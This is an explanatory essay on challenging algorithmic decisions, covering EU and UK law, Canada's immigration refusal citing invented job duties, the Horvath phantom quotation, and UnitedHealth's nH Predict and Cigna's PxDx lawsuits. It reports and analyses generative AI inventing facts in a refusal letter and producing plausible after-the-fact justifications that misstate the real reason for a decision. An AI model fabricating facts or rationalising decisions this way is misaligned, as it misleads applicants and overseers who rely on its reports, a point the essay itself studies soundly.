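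Someone may also be an exception to a generally sound pattern. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" identifies the factor that makes the prediction doubtful, but only someone who knows about both the diet and the disease will recognise the problem.

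Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. Marta could ask what would happen without the bill, and a case worker who had seen similar files might suggest that question first. Under their standard, the answer would have to show a serious possibility of error, enough to make the company review the decision, but not prove that she deserved the contract. That seems the right standard, because an applicant can hardly prove the whole case before anyone reviews the file.

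### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Case workers and systems that answer questions about each refusal cost money. Some critics also see a double standard, since people who make decisions without software rarely have to explain themselves in such detail. These critics would rather study a model's effects on society, or have independent institutions check its safety as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives leave individuals with no way to act for themselves, but they do not say how much expense is justified to give people that ability.

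Most of the benefit in Marta's case comes from showing her four lines that the agency already holds and recalculating one sum. A company could do this for every refusal and keep its case workers for decisions about mortgages and jobs. It could not provide an hour with a statistician for a €10 phone contract. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to allowing unlimited questions than to disclosing the record.

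People who know how a model works can game it by changing their details. Huang and Grote note that better-off people are usually more able to do this, so explanations could widen inequality over time. How serious gaming is depends on what raises the score. If Marta learns that unpaid bills count against her, she may pay her bills on time, which should benefit lenders. But if she learns that the agency gives points for applying from an expensive phone, she can borrow one, and the score becomes less informative. Challenges to past decisions carry less risk of gaming because they concern facts that the applicant can no longer change.

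Someone who asks enough questions could also reconstruct the model or infer private facts about the people in its training data. The methods researchers are developing to prevent this require a cap on the number of questions. Huang and Grote accept a cap and would set it according to the stakes, though each question it rules out makes it less likely that someone like Yaojun will find the flaw.

The Court has dealt most directly with the objection about secrecy, by sending disputed material to a regulator or judge. This procedure is fair in principle but could be very slow. CK's reference to Luxembourg alone took three years, and the Vienna court then had to apply the answer to her case. Later applicants can rely on the ruling, but they may still wait a long time if the regulator has few people who can read a scoring model.

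### Britain's test of human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. EU law generally forbids significant decisions made by software alone unless an exception applies, while the new British rules generally permit them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

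British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. If an employee just signs off on whatever result the score produces, that should not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts, so a later government could make the test stricter or weaker.

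*SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* were decided too late to bind British courts, though the courts may take them into account. A British applicant has a right to contest an automated refusal, but a judge might not treat the agency's score as the decision or require as full an explanation as CK's.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person really judges the case, even if software heavily influenced them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A loan officer who weighed a credit score against other evidence would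 have to explain what part the score played.

Organisations cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026.

The right still has large gaps:

- It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
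- It leaves out systems that run critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.
- It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. If the GDPR entitles Marta to an explanation, she has to use the GDPR.
- It contains no right to contest the decision or have a person reconsider it.

Someone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that polices unsafe products. The authority can make a company correct or withdraw a system. This could be a powerful form of repair, but it does not by itself get a loan for the person who complained.

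BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets out how Europe's main consumer organisation would strengthen Article 86. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. It also argues that the ruling in CK's case should govern Article 86, partly because the wording is the same, though it is only similar. The GDPR requires information about the logic that a company applied to someone's data, whereas Article 86 requires an account of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A bank might try to satisfy Article 86 by writing that the score was one of three important considerations. BEUC's argument from the purpose of the right is stronger, since an explanation that cannot support a complaint would achieve very little. Even so, the judges in CK's case could rely on an express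 right to contest, and no such right accompanies Article 86.

It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for listed high-risk uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it appears to apply already. But the rule that classifies a credit-scoring system as high-risk is postponed. The text therefore allows a bank to argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. It also allows a customer to answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right along with the rest.

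The amendments also delay the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists this duty as subject to a grace period. Until the duty applies, a customer may have a right to ask about a system but no way of knowing that the bank uses one.

Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A private lender could therefore buy a scoring system in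 2029 and perhaps never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, if the model was already on sale in 2027. Those customers would then have to rely on the GDPR and show that the score had in effect decided their case. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22, and Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering them.

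## A Canadian immigration refusal that cited invented job duties

Canada's immigration department refused Kémy Adé permanent residence for a specific reason that she could check at once and that was false, whereas Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given CK too little information to check. Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate from the Sorbonne in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario when the refusal came in late February 2026, about a year after she had applied. The department wrote that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. It listed those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". The Canadian lawyer Powell (2026) writes in *When AI gets it wrong* that Adé had never done such work or told the department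 that she had.

According to a disclaimer in the letter, the department had used generative AI to help process the application, an officer had verified all the generated content, and AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Toronto Star first reported the case in March. It wrote, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, that this was believed to be the first refusal in which the department explicitly mentioned generative AI.

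### What the department has explained

The department says that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no part in it. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline gets her nationality wrong, quotes him as saying, "I would love to see what the officer saw." The press accounts do not report whether she then got permanent residence. The advice site Moving2Canada points out that correcting an error does not guarantee approval the second time.

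Nobody has publicly explained how the robot panels got into the letter. Vukelic thinks, plausibly, that the software "hallucinated" them, meaning that a language model made them up. But Moving2Canada reports that the refusal also cited a different occupation code from the one Adé had used. Canada classifies jobs by code, with a description of typical duties for each. A clerk may therefore have entered the wrong code, and the software may then have accurately described the wrong occupation. Another possibility is that text from another applicant's file ended up in Adé's. A better language model would help only if the model invented the duties. If the code was wrong, the department should check its data entry, and if files were mixed up, it should find out whether the other applicant was affected too.

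Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making" on applications, according to its briefing note for the minister, *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026). But the note also lists creating summaries among the department's current uses of generative AI, and describes an internal chatbot, launched in early 2026, that helps employees write, edit and summarise. No public evidence connects either one to Adé's letter.

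The two positions are consistent only if summarising an application is separate from deciding it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month as the refusal, classes creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". That may be true of summarising a staff meeting, but when an application depends on whether someone's duties match an occupation, a summary of those duties contains the facts that decide the case. An officer who relies on it has used AI in the decision, however the task is classed. The Australian judges in *Tickner v Chapman* had much the same objection to a minister who relied on a summary.

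In the strategy, the department also promises to validate AI-generated information "rigorously" against reliable sources. Adé's application was such a source, and comparing it with the letter would have taken a minute or two.

In April a senator asked what guarantees protected applicants from AI mistakes. Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, answered that AI made no final decisions and was used to sort files. When the senator asked whether the sorting itself might go wrong, Moreau said his understanding was that "they are not triaging people", according to the Senate of Canada's *QUESTION PERIOD* (2026). But the department's briefing note describes several tools that triage applications. Moreau's answers also did not resolve the senator's first question, since an officer can make the final decision and still rely on false text.

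### The stated reason and the reason that moved the officer

If the department is right that AI had no influence on the decision, then either the mention of robot panels came from another source, perhaps an ordinary human mix-up, or the officer refused for another reason and the letter misreported the decision. If the officer took the duties from generated text and based the refusal on them, the department's account is wrong.

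Adé cannot tell which of these happened, and what she should do next depends on it. If the officer believed that she built control panels, a letter from McMaster would correct the mistake. But the officer may have thought that her documents didn't show enough hours of work, and software may then have written a letter about something else. In that case, correcting the description of her duties would leave the objection in place, and the department might refuse her again on a ground she had never had a chance to answer. If the officer signed without considering the application, there is no ground for her to answer.

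Officials have always been able to give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. Language models make this much easier, and it can now happen without anyone intending to mislead. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue that agencies should not use generated text to justify a decision reached by other means.

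In their hypothetical example, an agency scores disability claims by the words in the medical file, and a claimant needs 100 points. The program deducts 50 points because she can walk, then reduces the deduction to 25 because she uses a walker and can manage only 300 feet. Anyone can follow this calculation. A machine-learning system trained on past cases, however, might deduct 20 points in some circumstances and 30 in others, then find exceptions to those exceptions, until nobody could explain the total. The agency might then have a language model, tuned on past rulings, write an opinion supporting the result.

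Such an opinion could mention the walker, cite suitable precedents and read like one an official had written, but it would still be an imitation of the reasons people gave in similar cases. A claimant could disprove every sentence without affecting the calculation that produced her score.

Pasquale and Malgieri partly blame next-word prediction, but even an excellent lawyer, given only the file and the result, could not report why somebody else had reached it. The lawyer could only suggest reasons that would have justified the result.

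A critic might answer that officials also often reach a conclusion quickly and work out the reasons later, and that they may be wrong about what persuaded them. Eugene Volokh, a law professor whom Pasquale and Malgieri discuss, has proposed that AI could replace appellate judges. If the purpose of an opinion is to show that the result is defensible, it may not matter who wrote it or when. This is a fair point about questions of law, where a reader can test the written argument, but it is much less persuasive when the reason is a fact about one person, because she needs to know which fact the officer relied on before she can correct it. Officers are also more likely to notice that an applicant is an immunologist if they have to write out her duties from her reference letter.

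Generated wording can still be harmless if the officer first records the ground for refusal and the document that supports it. Software can then turn that note into a clear letter, and anyone can compare the letter with the note. The risk comes from giving the software a decision and asking it to find a reason.

Pasquale and Malgieri would also accept scoring without written reasons when it speeds up urgent grants of benefits. They cite a study of 1,041,383 American disability applicants, of whom 36 per cent succeeded at first and 59 per cent eventually. More than 200,000 people therefore probably waited for money they were due. Someone whose claim succeeds has little need to contest the decision, so faster approval is worth the missing explanation. Similarly, Canada's immigration department lets some of its tools approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications, but lets none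 of them refuse an application.

### How Canadian courts review reasons

An applicant can ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review of a refusal. The judge decides whether the refusal was reasonable, not whether the applicant deserves permanent residence. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. The judge checks the officer's reasons against the evidence and does not ordinarily supply better reasons to uphold the refusal. A department that had a sound ground for refusing an applicant but gave her a false one may therefore lose. A refusal based on job duties that appear nowhere in the file would be very hard to defend.

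Adé would not have to prove that AI caused the error. In *Haghshenas* (2023), which Law360 Canada calls the leading authority, a man argued that the department had used AI, through a program called Chinook, to refuse his work permit. The department describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays application data more conveniently and contains no AI. Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He also held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, stress that applicants can still challenge the use of software. The applicant has to connect the tool to a particular error, such as overlooked evidence or inadequate reasons.

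Later cases that Karas and Asadi discuss show how this works:

- In *Raja* (2023), the applicant complained that Chinook had made the process unfair but had no evidence that it had caused the officer to miss anything important. He lost.
- In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. The judge accepted that officers may use stock phrases but found the reasoning illogical, and set the refusal aside.
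- In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not properly considered a student's explanation of her study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but a tool that gives an officer a truncated view of an application can lead to an unreasonable decision.

This approach suits Adé because the error is plain from the letter and her application. It offers less to someone whose generated summary is wrong but believable. If software had described Adé as an immunologist but left out the laboratory work that matched the occupation she claimed, the refusal would have looked like an ordinary judgement about weak evidence. She would have needed to show what the officer had read, and the department would have held the only copy.

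Canada's immigration department may not even keep the material that its Chinook software generates. In *Mehrara* (2024), the judge set aside a study permit refusal because the reasons did not answer the applicant's detailed evidence. The judge did not need the Chinook material to decide the case, but cautioned that systematically deleting it may not be best practice, especially where the tool has flagged a risk. The case for keeping generated summaries is even stronger, because without the summary nobody can establish whether the officer misread the file or the software misdescribed it.

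### A false quotation, apparently without AI

In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, the invented text was a quotation attributed to a court. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the Refugee Protection Division, part of Canada's refugee tribunal, stripped a 37-year-old man of his refugee status in 2024. He had lived in Canada since 2016. The government had learned that a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing a former partner. He said he had known nothing of the case and that the police force he once worked for had invented the charges in retaliation.

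People who committed a "serious non-political crime" before they were admitted cannot get refugee status, so the tribunal had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that harassment was. Justice Angus Grant found no such statement in any of the court's rulings. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase without a citation. But no court had written this quotation, and it appeared to settle the central question. He also found other errors and sent the case back for a new decision.

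The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that nobody had raised AI in the case and that he did not think the tribunal had used it. He suspects the tribunal member carelessly misread some of the large volume of case law the government had supplied. The judge called it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about, but he did not need to find out because the tribunal's reasons failed whatever the cause.

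Applicants can be very good at catching errors about their own lives but poor at catching errors about the law. Adé spotted the error in her letter when she read it, because she knows what she does for a living. Few refugees could tell that a quotation attributed to the Federal Court is false. Someone has to search the rulings, which usually means paying a lawyer, and the man in *Horvath* waited until late 2026 for a judge to reject a decision made in 2024.

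### What the remedies would have caught

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has sent an officer's decision note with most refusals of temporary applications since July 2025, and with most refusals of permanent residence since 26 May 2026. The officer who made the final decision writes the note, according to the department's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The department excludes humanitarian applications and may remove sensitive passages from the notes. Applicants who go to court should state that they have not received reasons, even if they have the note, so that the court can request the complete version and check whether anything was removed.

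Adé was refused three months too early to receive an officer's note. A note would not have prevented the refusal, since it arrives with the refusal, but it could have told her more. If the officer had written about missing hours while the letter described robot panels, Adé would have known that the letter was wrong about the decision and that she also had to answer the point about hours. If the note had also mentioned robot panels, she would have known that the false duties had probably influenced the decision itself. This assumes that the officer writes the note independently. If the officer drafted it with the same tool, from the same summary, it would repeat the mistake in a more official place. A note would not have helped in *Horvath* either, because the tribunal had already given written reasons and they contained the false quotation.

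Disclosure did even less to stop the error in Adé's letter, which already included a disclaimer. The disclaimer alerted her lawyer and the press to a possible cause, and critics of the department's use of AI still praised the department's openness. But it covered "all generated content" without identifying any of it. A useful disclaimer would mark the generated passages and name the officer who had checked them against the file.

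*Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings* (2026), issued by Canada's refugee tribunal, the Immigration and Refugee Board, took effect on 7 September. It requires anyone who submits text that AI has generated or materially changed to declare it and name the person who verified it. They may not use AI at all to write an asylum seeker's account of what happened. These rules apply to the parties and their lawyers, some of whom have filed invented citations, but not to tribunal members, whom the board separately directs not to use AI in writing decisions. If AI had no part in *Horvath*, as Ivanyi believes, a declaration would have revealed nothing in that case.

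Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 that restrict judges' use of generative AI. The courts hold that it cannot replace a judge's reasoning and that judging must remain a human responsibility (Global News, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, 2026). This is the right principle for the problem that Pasquale and Malgieri describe, because it requires the reasons to come from the person who decides. The guidelines do not apply to federal immigration officers, who already had a similar rule. The department told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*). Either the officer in Adé's case broke that rule and nobody noticed before the letter went out, or the officer followed it and the rule was too narrow to cover the faulty text.

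Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, pointed New Canadian Media to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application for temporary residence. Adé applied for permanent residence, so the figure may not apply to her case. But an officer working at that speed has little chance of checking a generated summary against the documents it summarizes.

Checking the text against its source would have caught both errors, and software could do much of that checking. A program could have compared the occupation code in Adé's refusal with the code on her form and stopped the letter when they differed. Another could have searched the Federal Court's rulings for the quotation in *Horvath*. Neither check requires judging whether the applicant should succeed. The department could also send applicants its summary of their duties before refusing them, much as Huang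 and Grote recommend that banks ask customers to confirm their records. Adé would have corrected her summary immediately, though this step would delay some refusals by a week or two.

To repair the practice, the department would need to go beyond reopening one file and find the other letters with the same disclaimer, then check the facts they state against the applications, starting with the refusals. Many of those applicants may have had no lawyer, and some may have believed their refusal was correct because its errors were more plausible than the invented duties in this case.

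## nH Predict: insurance denials and what appeals reveal

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of private Medicare plans in the United States, says its doctors decide when to stop paying, much as Canada's immigration department says an officer decided Kémy Adé's application. The families who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 allege that it used the program in place of those doctors.

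Medicare is public health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024 about 33 million people got it through a private insurer, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorisation, or approval before treatment starts, for many expensive services. They also review some stays while the patient is still in the facility, to decide whether to keep paying.

### From an estimate to the end of coverage

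A UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth carries out these reviews. Its program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the insurance industry. According to UnitedHealth Group's own court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the program estimates the length of stay, how much the patient's abilities will improve, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also reports where similar patients went afterwards.

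Suppose an 84-year-old woman breaks her hip and the program estimates a stay of 17 days. The company says such estimates are visible to the facility, the patient, her family and naviHealth's care coordinator, typically a nurse or physical therapist. The coordinator uses the estimate to arrange help at home and to choose the date for checking whether she still qualifies for coverage. Medicare pays only while she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in a facility.

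On that date the coordinator collects her records and either extends the stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor. Coordinators may approve cases but not deny them, and the same rule applies to Canada's immigration tools. If the medical director finds that she no longer qualifies, she receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. She can then appeal, go home or pay for the rest of the stay herself.

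naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. The company says that the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorisation in May 2023. The dispute is therefore mostly about patients who are already in a facility.

Even if all of this is true, the estimate can affect who loses coverage without a doctor ever seeing the estimate, because it influences when and how often reviewers check a patient's coverage. Each check is another chance to make a mistake. If reviewers wrongly end coverage at 5 per cent of checks, a patient's chance of wrongly losing it is about 10 per cent over two checks and about 19 per cent over four. The company replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

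### What the families allege and what the company admits

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he went into hospital with those fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July, that somebody appealed on his behalf and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies most of the rest or says it doesn't know. Both sides accept that he lost his coverage but disagree about what ended it.

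The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict ended it. They also allege that the company knew two figures: patients who appealed these denials won about 90 per cent of the time, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The company denies the allegations, and an Optum spokesperson told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations. (Optum is the part of UnitedHealth that runs naviHealth.)

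Outside the lawsuit, the news site STAT reported that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target only makes sense as an average over many patients. A coordinator could extend one patient's stay, but would need shorter stays for others to meet the target. This would put real pressure on coordinators, and medical directors see only the cases that coordinators send them, but it would not prove that the directors followed the estimate.

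US Senate staff reported in October 2024 that the company's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced both together, the increase can't be attributed to either one alone. No court has yet decided whether the program or the doctors made the decisions.

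### A lawsuit about a promise

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on these matters. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's summary, lists unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair insurance practices among the dismissed claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts survived because the company's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the contract claims extend only to breaches of those documents.

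The court will therefore decide whether the company kept its promise about who makes decisions, not whether Lokken needed a twentieth day of rehabilitation. An insurer that had made no such promise might have avoided the lawsuit. The promise is also loosely worded. Coordinators are licensed health professionals, so the company could argue that "clinical services staff" covers cases where a coordinator did most of the work and a doctor signed at the end.

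The company wanted to start with one question, whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs, and to seek judgment on that before handing over anything else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026 she ruled on what the company must produce, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| Subject | The company must produce | The judge refused |
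|---|---|---|
| The program | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors, and who they were | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Reviews | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for the other kinds of facility, where the company does not use the program |
| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
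| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care, and papers on buying naviHealth for that purpose | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Oversight | The work of the company's AI Review Board, and government investigations of AI in post-acute care | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The records start before 2019 so that the plaintiffs can compare how staff worked before and after the program arrived. That comparison, along with the pay and performance records, could show whether the 1 per cent target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

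The judge denied the families the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to their claim of a broken promise about who decides coverage. In Idaho, participants got the state's formula because the case was about whether the formula worked. The difference makes sense legally, but it means the families may find out who ended Lokken's coverage without finding out whether the program's estimate for him was any good.

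InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company got until that date to hand over the documents because some of the records go back nearly nine years. The two sides have since argued about money. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' main theory, that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had paid for. On 1 September the magistrate judge allowed the company to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

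If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, each member's compensation may not depend on what a family such as Lokken's spent on care. The plaintiffs have proposed an alternative measure based on the broken coverage terms.

In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September the magistrate judge told the parties to propose a new schedule, so both dates may slip. Georgetown Law's list of filings showed no ruling on the class or the merits by 18 September 2026.

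### What a 90 per cent overturn rate shows

The 90 per cent figure widely cited as the program's "error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the denials that nobody appealed.

Nationally, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in whole or part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials and that insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed ones.

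If every appeal was decided correctly, the reversed denials were wrong and the upheld ones were right, but the denials nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong. So if people appeal a share *a* of denials and reviewers reverse a share *r* of those, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

| Per 10,000 denials | Appealed | Reversed | Upheld | Untested | Possible share wrong |
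|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 1,150 | 928 | 222 | 8,850 | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | 20 | 18 | 2 | 9,980 | 0.2% to 99.98% |

So the plaintiffs' own figures are compatible with a program that is almost always right and with one that is almost always wrong. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't work out the program's actual error rate from these figures. The tiny number of appeals also makes the alarming 90 per cent figure less informative.

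Appeals also may not reach the right answer. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the first reviewer made a reasonable decision on the file. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review appeals more carefully, which would raise the overturn rate even if the quality of first decisions stayed the same.

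Figures for 2025 are less useful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests. The rate may not really have fallen from 80.7 per cent, because the new figure covers six insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by its membership. Federal rules also let insurers publish the percentage without saying how many people appealed. If the share who appealed was still 11.5 per cent, between 7.7 and 96.2 per cent of denials were wrong.

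Denial rates can mislead too. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8 per cent of requests, the highest share among the insurers KFF compared, and Elevance denied 4.2 per cent, the lowest. But UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so each issued roughly 13 denials per 100 members.

We would learn much more from a random sample of denials that nobody appealed than from another year of overturn rates. If independent doctors reviewed a sample of 400, they could estimate to within about five percentage points what share were wrong. They would have to judge each denial on the records available at the time, and separately note whether a missing document would have changed the decision. A court or regulator could order this review without seeing any source code.

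### One denial a second

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit in California over a system called PxDx. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna has said publicly that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine tests. It has also said that the system runs only after doctors have treated the patient, so nobody goes without care because of it. But a patient who has already been treated can still be billed if the claim is denied. Under the court's *Minute Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent a class, and Cigna has until 23 December to oppose the request.

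If the figure is right, doctors cannot have individually reviewed most of these claims, because nobody can open a medical record in a second, let alone compare it with a coverage rule. The average could still include a few longer reviews. A doctor who signs 100 denials in 100 seconds may have spent 90 seconds on one unusual claim and clicked through the rest.

Longer review times prove much less, because a doctor can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, or read all of it and still defer to the program. If a regulator set a minimum time per case, doctors would probably take longer without reviewing more carefully. The regulator would learn more from how often doctors overrule the program and whether they catch errors an auditor has planted in the files.

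The same kind of calculation could test UnitedHealth's account. If its 122 medical directors decide 200,000 cases a year between them, each has about an hour per case, which is enough to read a record and call the facility. At two million cases, each has less than seven minutes per case, which is probably only enough to read the coordinator's summary.

A doctor's one-second sign-off on a denial may do little harm when the coverage rule is simple. If a plan covers a test only for listed diagnoses, a program can compare the test and diagnosis codes, and a doctor who glances at the result adds nothing. The insurer should then label the denial as automated and give the patient a quick way to show that someone entered the wrong diagnosis. Some laws require a clinician to make such denials, which may be one reason insurers keep the signature.

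### Who appeals

People still appeal few Medicare Advantage denials, but the share rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024. It ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Patients' determination is unlikely to differ twelvefold between insurers, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the services involved, the insurers' procedures and doctors' willingness to file the paperwork. Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, whose doctors may settle disagreements before they become appeals.

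Figures from traditional Medicare, the version the government runs itself, suggest that people don't simply appeal the denials they are most likely to win. KFF found that in 2022 they appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. We can't tell from the overturn rate whether only people with an overwhelming case appealed equipment denials, or whether many others would have won but never tried.

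Patients who don't appeal a denial don't necessarily agree with it. Some may be put off by confusing language. In earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding specific terms their insurer used. Nearly seven in ten now call prior authorisation a burden. Patients in nursing facilities may also be too ill, frail or confused to appeal, and their bill grows each day they stay to contest the denial. A relative often has to handle the appeal while arranging care at home.

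### Appeal letters drafted by AI

Language models can do some of that work. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents them as a way for patients to fight back against insurers that also use AI. A patient can give a model the denial letter, the plan's coverage document and the medical notes, and ask it to explain the reason for the denial and draft a reply.

For the woman with the broken hip, a useful draft would focus on Medicare's test rather than on nH Predict. It would cite the therapist's notes on what skilled treatment she needs each day and why she can't get it at home. If the notes lack these details, her daughter can use the tool to work out what to ask the therapist for. That may help more than the letter, since missing documents seem to explain some of the denials that insurers later reverse. If the tool invents a plausible symptom to fill the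 gap, it would damage her case, so someone who knows her should check every fact before sending the letter.

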